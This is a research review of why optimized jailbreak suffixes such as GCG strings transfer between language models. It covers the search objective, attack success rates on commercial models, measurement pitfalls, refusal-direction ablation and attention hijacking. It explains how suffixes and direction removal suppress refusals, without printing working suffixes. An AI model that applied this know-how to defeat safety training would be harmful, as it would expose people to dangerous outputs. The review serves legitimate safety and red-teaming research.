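# Why optimized jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models: the internal explanations

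## What jailbreak suffixes are and what it means for one to transfer

A jailbreak suffix is a short, usually unreadable string of text that a user appends to a harmful request so that a language model answers instead of refusing. An automated search produces the suffix. The search needs access to a model's internals, so researchers run it on a source model, an open model whose weights they can download. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems that were not used in the search. A suffix shows cross-model transfer when it works on such a system, called the target model. Researchers still disagree about what inside the models causes this transfer.

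### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Different model families often split the same text into different tokens.

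Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately, and the rest comes from attention. For each token, attention gives the earlier tokens weights between 0 and 1, transforms their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the current token's vector. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that attention is the only component that moves information from one token to another. A suffix can therefore affect the answer only through attention.

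Chat software wraps the user's message in a template before passing it to the model, with one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The fixed tokens between the end of the message and the start of the reply are the chat-template tokens. They are identical for every request and they come last, so how the reply begins depends on the information that attention has added to their vectors.

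Language models learn to refuse through training. A model is first trained to predict text from a large corpus that includes harmful material. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, including some refusals, and often follow this with preference optimization, which uses human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better. Common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) notes that this training is closely tied to the chat template. Fine-tuning and preference optimization make refusal the likely reply to a harmful request, but they do not necessarily remove the model's ability to comply. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture that if training only weakens an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will still be able to bring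 it back, and they consider their results consistent with it.

### What the search optimizes, and why transfer is surprising

Most of the suffixes in this literature come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that Zou and colleagues introduced. GCG does not search for a particular harmful text. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply with an affirmative phrase restating the request. Formally, it tries to lower

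L = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix),

where p is the source model's own probability. The gradient of L gives a rough estimate of which token replacements would help; the search tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will carry on.

L involves only the source model. Its gradient depends on that model's weights, while a target model has different weights, often a different chat template, and sometimes a different tokenizer, which changes even the sequence of tokens. Transfer is less puzzling for a role-play jailbreak in plain English, which any competent model understands, than for a suffix, which is mostly noise to a human reader. Zou and colleagues did find readable scraps in some of their suffixes, including what amounts to an instruction to begin with an affirmation, but their baseline is evidence against these scraps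 explaining the suffixes' success. When they told GPT-3.5 in plain words to start its answer affirmatively, it complied with 5.7% of the harmful requests, compared with at least 34.3% when they used suffixes.

Researchers have known since 2014 that a small perturbation that fools one image classifier often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that separately trained networks learn the same fragile but predictive features of the data, so an attack on those features carries over. For language models, Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which roughly half of a set of three-token prompts, found on GPT-2 to elicit toxic text, also worked on a later OpenAI model. In one of their own runs, transfer to closed models first rose as the suffix improved on its source models, then fell as the search continued, which they read as possible overfitting. Together, these results suggest that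 a suffix's effect is partly general and partly specific to its source models.

### Universality is not cross-model transfer

A suffix can generalize in two ways. Universality means that it works on many requests to the same model, and cross-model transfer means that it works on a model that wasn't used in the search. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call these intra-model and inter-model transfer. Papers differ in what they mean by "universal". Zou and colleagues use it for success across requests, whereas Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, use it for success across models.

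In the 2023 results, success on new requests did not always come with success on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and it worked on that model for 98% of 100 requests not used in the optimization. Suffixes that they optimized on two sizes of Vicuna worked on none of 388 requests to Anthropic's Claude 2.

Much of the best evidence about mechanism concerns universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues produced 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each for a single harmful request. They combined these with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts, all for that one model. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Ball and colleagues tested whether similarity between two requests predicts that a suffix made for one will work on the other. They had 990,000 observations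 for each of four models, but none of these tested a suffix made on one model against another. They also found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Universality is easier to explain than transfer between models. All of a model's refusals come from the same weights, and a suffix that disables whatever those refusals have in common will work on many requests. Explaining transfer also requires assuming that the target model's refusals depend on something similar enough for the same suffix to disable it. Several explanations for transfer depend on this assumption, which studies of a single model cannot establish.

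### The 2023 results on closed models

For their transfer experiment, Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on two sizes of Vicuna and once on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 388 new harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attempt succeeded.

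| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a plain instruction to begin affirmatively | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Several suffixes in turn, success if any works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

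The bottom row, which people usually quote, does not describe any single suffix, and its GPT-3.5 figure is nearly double that of the best single suffix in the table. The paper is also inconsistent. Its overview of results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models.

Claude 2 is the clear exception, with a success rate of 2.1% even when every suffix was tried. Zou and colleagues suspected that some failures on Claude came from a content filter applied before the model in Anthropic's chat interface but not in its API. They also conjectured that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Adding Guanaco as a source model raised the success rate sharply on Claude 1 but lowered it on GPT-4, so adding source models did not always improve transfer.

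These 2023 figures are out of date. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Later attempts to reproduce the general claim had more modest results, beginning with Meade and colleagues, who found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings from a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family on seven other models. The strings succeeded about 25 to 36% of the time within the family, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so the results are not directly comparable to those of 2023. In both sets of results, transfer depends heavily on the pair of models.

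### How measurement shapes the puzzle

An attack success rate is the share of tested requests for which the suffix yields a harmful answer. The early method of judging answers was string matching, in which a program looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. Zou and colleagues describe their criterion as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which might need human judgement, while Meade and colleagues describe the metric as string-based and reprint its phrases. The list includes apologies, but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". String matching can therefore count a detailed harmful answer as a refusal because it mentions that the act is illegal, and count gibberish as a success because it contains none of the phrases.

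Another language model can judge the answers instead. A widely used judge comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which starts from the observation that an answer may contain nothing useful even if it doesn't refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which require the model to decide whether the answer explicitly refuses, and then to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific it is.

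A made-up case shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose a model receives ten harmful requests, each with the same suffix, and answers each one once. Suppose also that the model judge accepts only answers that do not refuse and that score at least 4 on both scales.

| Answers | Content | Successes by string matching | Successes by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Apology and refusal | 0 | 0 |
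| 2 | Affirmative opening, then unrelated words | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | The request repeated as a title, nothing more | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Vague general remarks | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Specific, convincing answer | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Specific, convincing answer that calls the act illegal | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | Success rate | 60% | 30% |

The same ten answers give a success rate of 60% or 30% depending on the judge, and only two answers count as successes under both. Gaps of about this size occur in practice. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored direct GCG attacks on two small open models both ways. On a Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as judge. On a Llama model from Meta, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

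Using models as judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods that ran on the same underlying model and found that they differed substantially in how well they agreed with human labels. Results also depend on the cut-off for success. Angell and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues both use versions of the StrongREJECT judge that give a score from 0 to 1, but Angell and colleagues count a success from 0.5 and Ben-Tov and colleagues from 0.65, so an answer that scores 0.6 is a success in the first study but a borderline case in the second.

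For transfer the more serious worry is a judge whose errors vary with the model it is judging. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of real failures that it accepts by mistake. They give an example of two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two (the figures imply that it wrongly accepts 16% of failures on one model and 30% on the other). A reader would conclude that the suffix transfers better to the second model, and would be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case, an earlier study whose judges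 often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance and rarely made that mistake elsewhere. They add that nonsense suffixes may provoke confused answers which judges are prone to accept.

Some models also answer harmful requests without a suffix. Meade and colleagues therefore report the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and set negative differences to zero. This correction can be large. Without a suffix, Koala-7B, one of the open models they tested, gave harmful answers to 32% of requests from a standard benchmark, and Lima-7B to 76%. In the 2023 table, the correction would lower GPT-4's best figure from 46.9 to 38.9 points and leave Claude's unchanged. But subtraction also caps the measured effect, since a suffix can add at most 24 points on a model that already complies 76% of the time. In their transfer plots, Ball and colleagues instead drop the requests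 that the target model answers without a suffix.

A measured success rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Language models usually sample their answers, so a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. If one answer succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent answers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 10% and K at 10, that is 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B fifty times on each of 160 requests without any jailbreak, and got at least one answer that the judge accepted for 83% of them, though many of the requests were fairly innocuous. This affects the 2023 figures for PaLM-2, for which Zou and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any one of them complied. They ran the GPT and Claude models at a setting meant to give the same answer every time. The 36.1% success rate for a single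 suffix on PaLM-2 is compatible with a success rate per answer as low as 5.4%.

Angell and colleagues draw ten answers per prompt and distinguish a jailbreak's strength, the mean score, from its success, the highest score. If the ten answers in the made-up case had all been replies to one request, the strength would still differ between the judges, at 0.6 and 0.3, but the jailbreak would be a full success under both.

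Taking the best of several suffixes has a similar effect. Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment on Llama 2 7B with three suffixes optimized directly on that model. The best suffix succeeded on 84.6% of the training requests, and the average was 50.0%. The original paper had reported 88%. Depending on whether they see the best result or the average, readers may look for an explanation of strong transfer or of erratic transfer.

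### The candidate explanations

One proposed explanation involves the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. A suffix that pushes a request away from this direction in the source model would do the same in a target model whose refusals work similarly. Another explanation is that most of what attention writes into the chat-template tokens comes from the suffix, which crowds out the harmful request. This could happen in any transformer. Angell and colleagues argue that models that represent ordinary text similarly also share the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. However, similar outputs for similar inputs might be enough for transfer, whatever happens inside the two models. The underlying cause may instead be common ancestry, where one model is derived from the other, was trained on its answers, or shares its training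 data or tokenizer.

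## The view that suffixes work by moving models away from a refusal direction

Developers safety-train very different models on much the same task, using similar examples. The refusal-direction view starts from the idea that the models therefore solve the task in similar ways.

In the strongest version of this view, each model represents the need to refuse as a direction in its residual stream. The model refuses if a request's activations (the values of the residual stream at a given layer and token) point far enough along that direction, and a successful suffix moves them the opposite way. Suffixes would then transfer because the directions in different models respond to the same features of text, so tokens that cause this movement in the source model also cause it in the target model. Some of the similarity may predate safety training. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More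 to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models already refuse some harmful requests before chat training, and that refusal directions taken from the chat versions also work in these earlier versions.

There is good evidence that refusal directions exist and that successful suffixes move activations away from them. This would explain transfer if the same tokens did it in two different models, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

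### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the chat-template tokens. For every layer and every one of these tokens they computed

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

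This gave many candidate vectors per model. They tried the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when they removed it and best caused refusal when they added it, with little other effect on the model. To remove the direction, they replaced each activation x by

x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, at every layer and every token. To add it, they added r to the activations at the layer it came from.

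Before the intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led the models to produce harmful answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did not broadly damage the models. When Arditi and colleagues removed it permanently by editing the weights, scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic tests stayed about the same, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

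One result suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on this direction. After the edit, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. After further tests, Arditi and colleagues doubted that the wording of the Llama prompt could explain the gap, so Llama 2 may have another way of sustaining a refusal.

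The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it might be harm or danger. They also call their work an existence proof and don't claim that their method of extracting the direction is the best one.

### What one suffix did to it

The suffix explanation grew out of an observation in the same paper. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and a suffix that worked on that model across many requests. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length, and each time measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

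The similarity to the refusal direction was high for the harmful instructions and stayed high when a random string followed them. With the suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The random strings rule out the possibility that any unreadable text at the end of a request would have the same effect. Part of the drop came through attention, which is the basis of a separate explanation for transfer.

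Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model, which they list as a limitation. Their finding also seems to conflict with an earlier study of representation engineering that they discuss, in which suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The findings can both be right if a model represents "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse", and a suffix disturbs only the refusal representation.

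### Ten thousand suffixes on each of four models

Ball and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They produced 10,000 suffixes on each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

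Ball and colleagues compute the refusal direction v as Arditi and colleagues do, and then define three quantities. Let a be the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, both at the token that ends the instruction and at the layer where v works best. Then

refusal connectivity = a · v,

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v,

orthogonal shift = ‖a′⊥ − a⊥‖,

where a⊥ is the part of a at right angles to v. Refusal connectivity describes the request before anyone attacks it. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the request back along the refusal direction, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves the request in all other directions together.

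Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 2). Without the suffix, the projection on the refusal direction is 4, which is the refusal connectivity. With the suffix, the projection is 1, so the push is 4 − 1 = 3. The part at right angles goes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), so the orthogonal shift is 1. If the refusal direction were (2, 0), the same movement would give a push of 6. Raw pushes from two models are therefore not comparable, because they depend on the length of each model's refusal direction. Ball and colleagues rescale each quantity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they analyse it.

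The analysis is a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) that a suffix succeeds on a request. A coefficient of 1 means that an increase of one standard deviation in a quantity multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Success rates vary widely between requests and between suffixes, so the regression gives every request and every suffix its own baseline (a "mixed-effects" regression). It also includes products of the three quantities, whose effects were mostly small. Ball and colleagues exclude every pair in which the suffix is used on the request it was made for.

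| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |
| Variance explained by the measured quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% | 4% |
| Variance explained with request and suffix baselines | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% | 67% | 98% |

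*Not statistically significant.

The first four columns cover suffixes tested on the model they were optimized for. A larger push is associated with more success on every model, and push has the largest coefficient on all of them except Vicuna. On Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by about 21. On Vicuna, the only one of the four without preference optimization, the request matters most, and requests that lie far along the refusal direction are much harder to jailbreak. The account fits Llama 3.2 least well, with the measured quantities explaining only 19% of the variance.

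The role of orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues used it as the only predictor, its coefficient was positive on all four models and reached 2.54 on Llama 2. When they added push to the regression, the Llama 2 coefficient for orthogonal shift became slightly negative. Suffixes that produce a large push probably tend to produce a large orthogonal shift too, and on Llama 2 the push seems to account for the positive coefficient that orthogonal shift had alone.

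Ball and colleagues also tested a rival predictor, the similarity in meaning between two requests, which mattered much less. They measured similarity in two ways, with the attacked model's own activations and with a separate model built to compare sentences. Greater similarity went with more success on every model, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variance by the first measure and 0.6% by the second. A suffix found for one kind of harmful request therefore does not work much better on similar requests than on others, as one would expect if suffixes act on something common to all of a model's refusals.

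### Does the push cause the success?

A regression shows only that push and success are correlated, so Ball and colleagues added two interventions. In one, they used Vicuna to write ten rephrasings of each request and found that versions with lower refusal connectivity were easier to jailbreak. But the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, and the larger one accounts for about 3% of the variation. The rephrasings could also place the request in a hypothetical scenario, which may weaken a refusal for other reasons.

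In the other, more direct intervention, Ball and colleagues altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The suffixes succeeded somewhat more often at the best setting, but too strong a preference made them worse. This supports a causal role for the push on Llama 3.2, the model where the regression was weakest. Success rates stayed low throughout, at about 2% of request–suffix pairs, and the researchers didn't test the suffixes on any other model.

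Conversely, strengthening the refusal direction can make suffixes less effective. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) attacked Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with a separate GCG suffix for each request. The suffixes succeeded 41% of the time, but only 18% of the time when the researchers strengthened the refusal direction on prompts that a detector flagged as harmful. This fits the view that suffixes work by weakening that direction. But as the yoga example shows, adding the direction can make a model refuse almost anything, so the result would be much the same if the suffixes worked in some other way.

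### One pair of models

Only the last two columns of the table cover transfer between models, and both involve the same two models. Each of these regressions uses 9,900 observations, compared with 990,000 for each single-model regression.

For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficient for push is 1.34. With refusal connectivity and orthogonal shift at their means, one standard deviation more push therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 3.8 (e^1.34). The regression's constant term is −6.47, so a typical request and suffix have a success probability of only about 0.15%. One standard deviation more push raises this to about 0.6%, and two raise it to about 2.2%. Transfer on this pair depends on suffixes with an unusually large push, or on requests and suffixes whose baseline odds of success are unusually high.

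In the reverse direction, from Qwen to Llama 3.2, the regression finds no significant effects, and the coefficient for push even has the wrong sign. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of successes. The constant term of −23.25 supports their explanation, because it implies odds of roughly one in 12 billion for a typical pair, which makes sense only as a result of too few successes. The Qwen-to-Llama results are therefore not evidence for or against the refusal-direction view.

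Similar refusal directions alone would predict about equal transfer both ways, because similarity is mutual. To explain the asymmetry, the view needs a further assumption about strength. For instance, Llama 3.2 might refuse more firmly than Qwen, so that a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals is more than strong enough for Qwen, while one just strong enough for Qwen is too weak for Llama 3.2.

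That is plausible, and Ball and colleagues describe the result as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so it may be easy to jailbreak with suffixes from any model. Two models aren't enough to separate these explanations, because the harder source is always paired with the easier target. Separating them would require testing several sources on the same target and one source on several targets.

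### What a push inside the target leaves unexplained

Even if the Llama-to-Qwen result held for every pair of models, it would not explain why suffixes transfer. The push in that regression is a change inside the target model, measured just before the target begins its answer. The result would show that suffixes succeed when they produce this change, but not why a string found on Llama 3.2 produces it in Qwen.

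The correlation is also less surprising than its size suggests. Arditi and colleagues' procedure selects the refusal direction because it controls refusal, so almost anything that stops a model from refusing should lower the model's projection onto that direction. Most other explanations of transfer predict the same drop, so a large push away from refusal in the target model is compatible with several of them. For example, if suffixes work by drawing attention away from the harmful request, less information about harm reaches the chat-template tokens and the projection falls.

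To support this view specifically, a study could test whether suffixes that push the source model further from its refusal direction also push the target model further from its own. It could then test whether this relationship is stronger for pairs of models whose refusal directions correspond more closely. Ball and colleagues' cross-model regressions don't include the size of the push in the source model or a measure of how closely the two directions correspond.

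### Refusal as more than one direction

The view also assumes that each model has a single refusal direction. Joad and colleagues tested this by computing separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds covered unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with a crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. One covered harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

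On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. The safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet Joad and colleagues found that adding any one of the 11 to a model's activations had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The style of refusal varied by direction. One produced reminders that the model isn't human, and another produced terse statements of confusion. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control. In their main comparison, they mostly added the directions at strengths so high that the model refused almost everything, which would hide differences, but they report the same pattern at lower strengths.

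Their results for removing directions are harder to reconcile. According to the paper's text, removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. But in a table of results on a common pool of refused requests, removing the main safety direction turned only 2 to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of request turned 70 to 87%. Both sets of results suggest at least that one category's direction misses part of what keeps the models refusing, and that the categories overlap considerably. Joad and colleagues found the same structure when they broke the activations of two of the models into simpler features. A core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others was specific to particular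 styles or subjects.

Other studies divide refusal differently. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched sets of prompts to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in six models. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for the matched control prompts. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Sun that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. That separation would fit the earlier finding that suffixes leave the representation of harmfulness largely unchanged.

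The refusal direction can also vary with the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the direction for Belarusian requests closely matched the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. An earlier study had reported roughly parallel directions in every language it tested. These comparisons are all within a single model, so the differences can't come from mismatched coordinates.

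This complicates the explanation of transfer without refuting it. A suffix that suppresses a core shared by all of the source model's refusals is more likely to work on a target with a similar core, regardless of either model's finer structure, but one that suppresses something specific to the source should fail on other models. A projection onto one direction cannot distinguish these cases. Some of what Ball and colleagues count as orthogonal shift may be movement along other refusal directions, which could be one reason the coefficient for that shift changes sign between models.

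### Comparing refusal directions between models

Claiming that two models have similar refusal directions requires a way to compare them, and comparing the vectors directly doesn't work because separately trained models number their coordinates in unrelated ways. Suppose a model has the refusal direction (1, 0). If we swap its two coordinates and adjust the weights to match, the new model gives exactly the same answers, but its refusal direction is (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0. Many models also have vectors with different numbers of coordinates, for which cosine similarity is undefined.

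Researchers therefore fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. They run both models on the same prompts and look for a matrix W that brings the first model's activation close to the second's on every prompt. They can then multiply the first model's refusal direction by W and compare the result with the second model's refusal direction.

This comparison has a trap in it. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, and a linear map carries averages to averages:

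W (harmful average − harmless average) = W (harmful average) − W (harmless average).

If researchers fit W on harmful and harmless prompts and it fits well, the right-hand side will be close to the second model's own refusal direction almost automatically. A high cosine similarity then shows that the map fits, but it is little evidence about refusal in particular.

Bosco and Srinivasan show that cosine similarity can be misleading. Without a map between the models, the refusal directions of two of their models had a cosine similarity of 0.01, which is what unrelated vectors of that size would give. After mapping, even random directions from the source model had similarities of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, because the map was biased toward that direction. They conclude that a claim of shared directions should rest on changes in behaviour and on tests of the map's structure.

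In their own behavioural test, Bosco and Srinivasan took the refusal direction from one model, mapped it into another, removed it there, and counted harmful answers. As controls, they removed the target model's own refusal direction and, separately, a random direction with no component along that refusal direction. The test is demanding in one respect, because some of the models have no attention. Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba are state-space models, which carry information through the text in a running summary that they update at each token. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the target answered.

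| Source and target of the direction | No intervention | Target's own direction removed | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
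| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

The mapped directions clearly have an effect that random ones don't. But we can't tell from the table alone that the effect came from the source model, because a flexible map may have supplied the target's refusal direction itself. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore repeated the test with a map that can only rotate. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it fits well only if the two models arrange the prompts in much the same shape. Removing the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate of harmful answers to 44% with Llama 3.1 as the source and 45% with Mistral. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, a harmful-request detector transferred from the source model did no better than chance.

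The rotation results were weaker on some other targets. RWKV-6, another model without attention, gave harmful answers 54.7% of the time after the mapped direction was removed, compared with 32.3% after a random one was removed. The map was also still built from both harmful and harmless prompts, so the problem with the averages is only partly resolved.

One way to close it is to keep harmful requests out of the fitting. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that operate software tools, fits its map on harmless inputs alone. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted theirs on about a thousand general conversations that were not chosen for their relevance to refusal. They did so for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then computed refusal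 directions in one model and used the map to suppress refusal in another. On three sets of harmful requests, their map worked better for this than any of the simpler maps they tried.

Sudakov and colleagues also found that layers do not correspond one to one. Their map rebuilt each layer of one model from a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and it did markedly worse when they restricted it to the single best-matching layer. Researchers often read the refusal direction at one "best" layer per model, so they may be comparing directions that don't quite correspond. Pairs of models that included Gemma matched less well than the rest.

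Together, these experiments make it likely that separately trained models have corresponding refusal directions, a premise of this view that has better support now than it did in 2024. But the experiments transfer a vector from one model to the other using a map fitted to that pair. A suffix reaches the target model as tokens, without such a map, so the target's own layers have to turn those tokens into a shift away from its refusal direction.

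*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) comes closer to testing that step. It searches for a suffix that imitates the effect of directly editing the activations that govern refusal, rather than one that makes an affirmative opening likely. If a common refusal direction were enough for transfer, such a suffix should be a good candidate. One suffix, optimized on Gemma 2 2B with 22 harmful requests, produced harmful answers to 45.5% of those requests and to 31.8% of 22 new ones from other categories. On Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from the same family, it produced no harmful answers to the original requests, and only one of the 22 answers (4.5%) passed the looser test of containing no refusal phrases. Suffixes did better on target models of similar or smaller size. The sample is tiny and the test involves few models, but it shows that a suffix can act on refusal in one model,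 generalize across requests there, and still have almost no effect on a closely related model.

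## The view that suffixes exploit attention mechanisms common to transformers

Another explanation for transfer is that all transformers process a suffix in much the same way. They all depend on attention to carry information about the request to the chat-template tokens, where a chat model determines how its reply begins. A suffix that takes over this attention in one model might therefore do the same in another. In its strongest form, this view requires only that each model must get information about the request through attention before it can refuse, even if the models represent harm or refusal differently.

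Token order makes this idea more plausible. In a chat model, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. The suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't change the vectors at the request's tokens. Any information in those vectors about the request being harmful is still available, and the suffix can only change how much of it later tokens pick up.

The evidence for this account is strong within single models, and most of it comes from Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's study of Gemma2-2B. There is much less evidence that the account explains transfer between models.

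### How one token crowds out another

Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. In each head, the token that is being updated has a query vector, and every token it can attend to has a key vector. The product of the query and a key gives a score s, and the head turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

where a_j is the weight on token j and the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can attend to. The weights always add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a chat-template token attends to one request token and one suffix token with equal scores. Each gets a weight of 0.5. If the suffix token's score rises by 2, its weight goes up to 0.88 and the request token's weight drops to 0.12, although nothing about the request has changed.

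The head then multiplies each token's weight by a transformed version of that token's vector. Added up over all heads, these products give the contribution of token j, written c_j here, and the sum of all the contributions is what attention writes into the residual stream at that layer:

y = Σ_j c_j.

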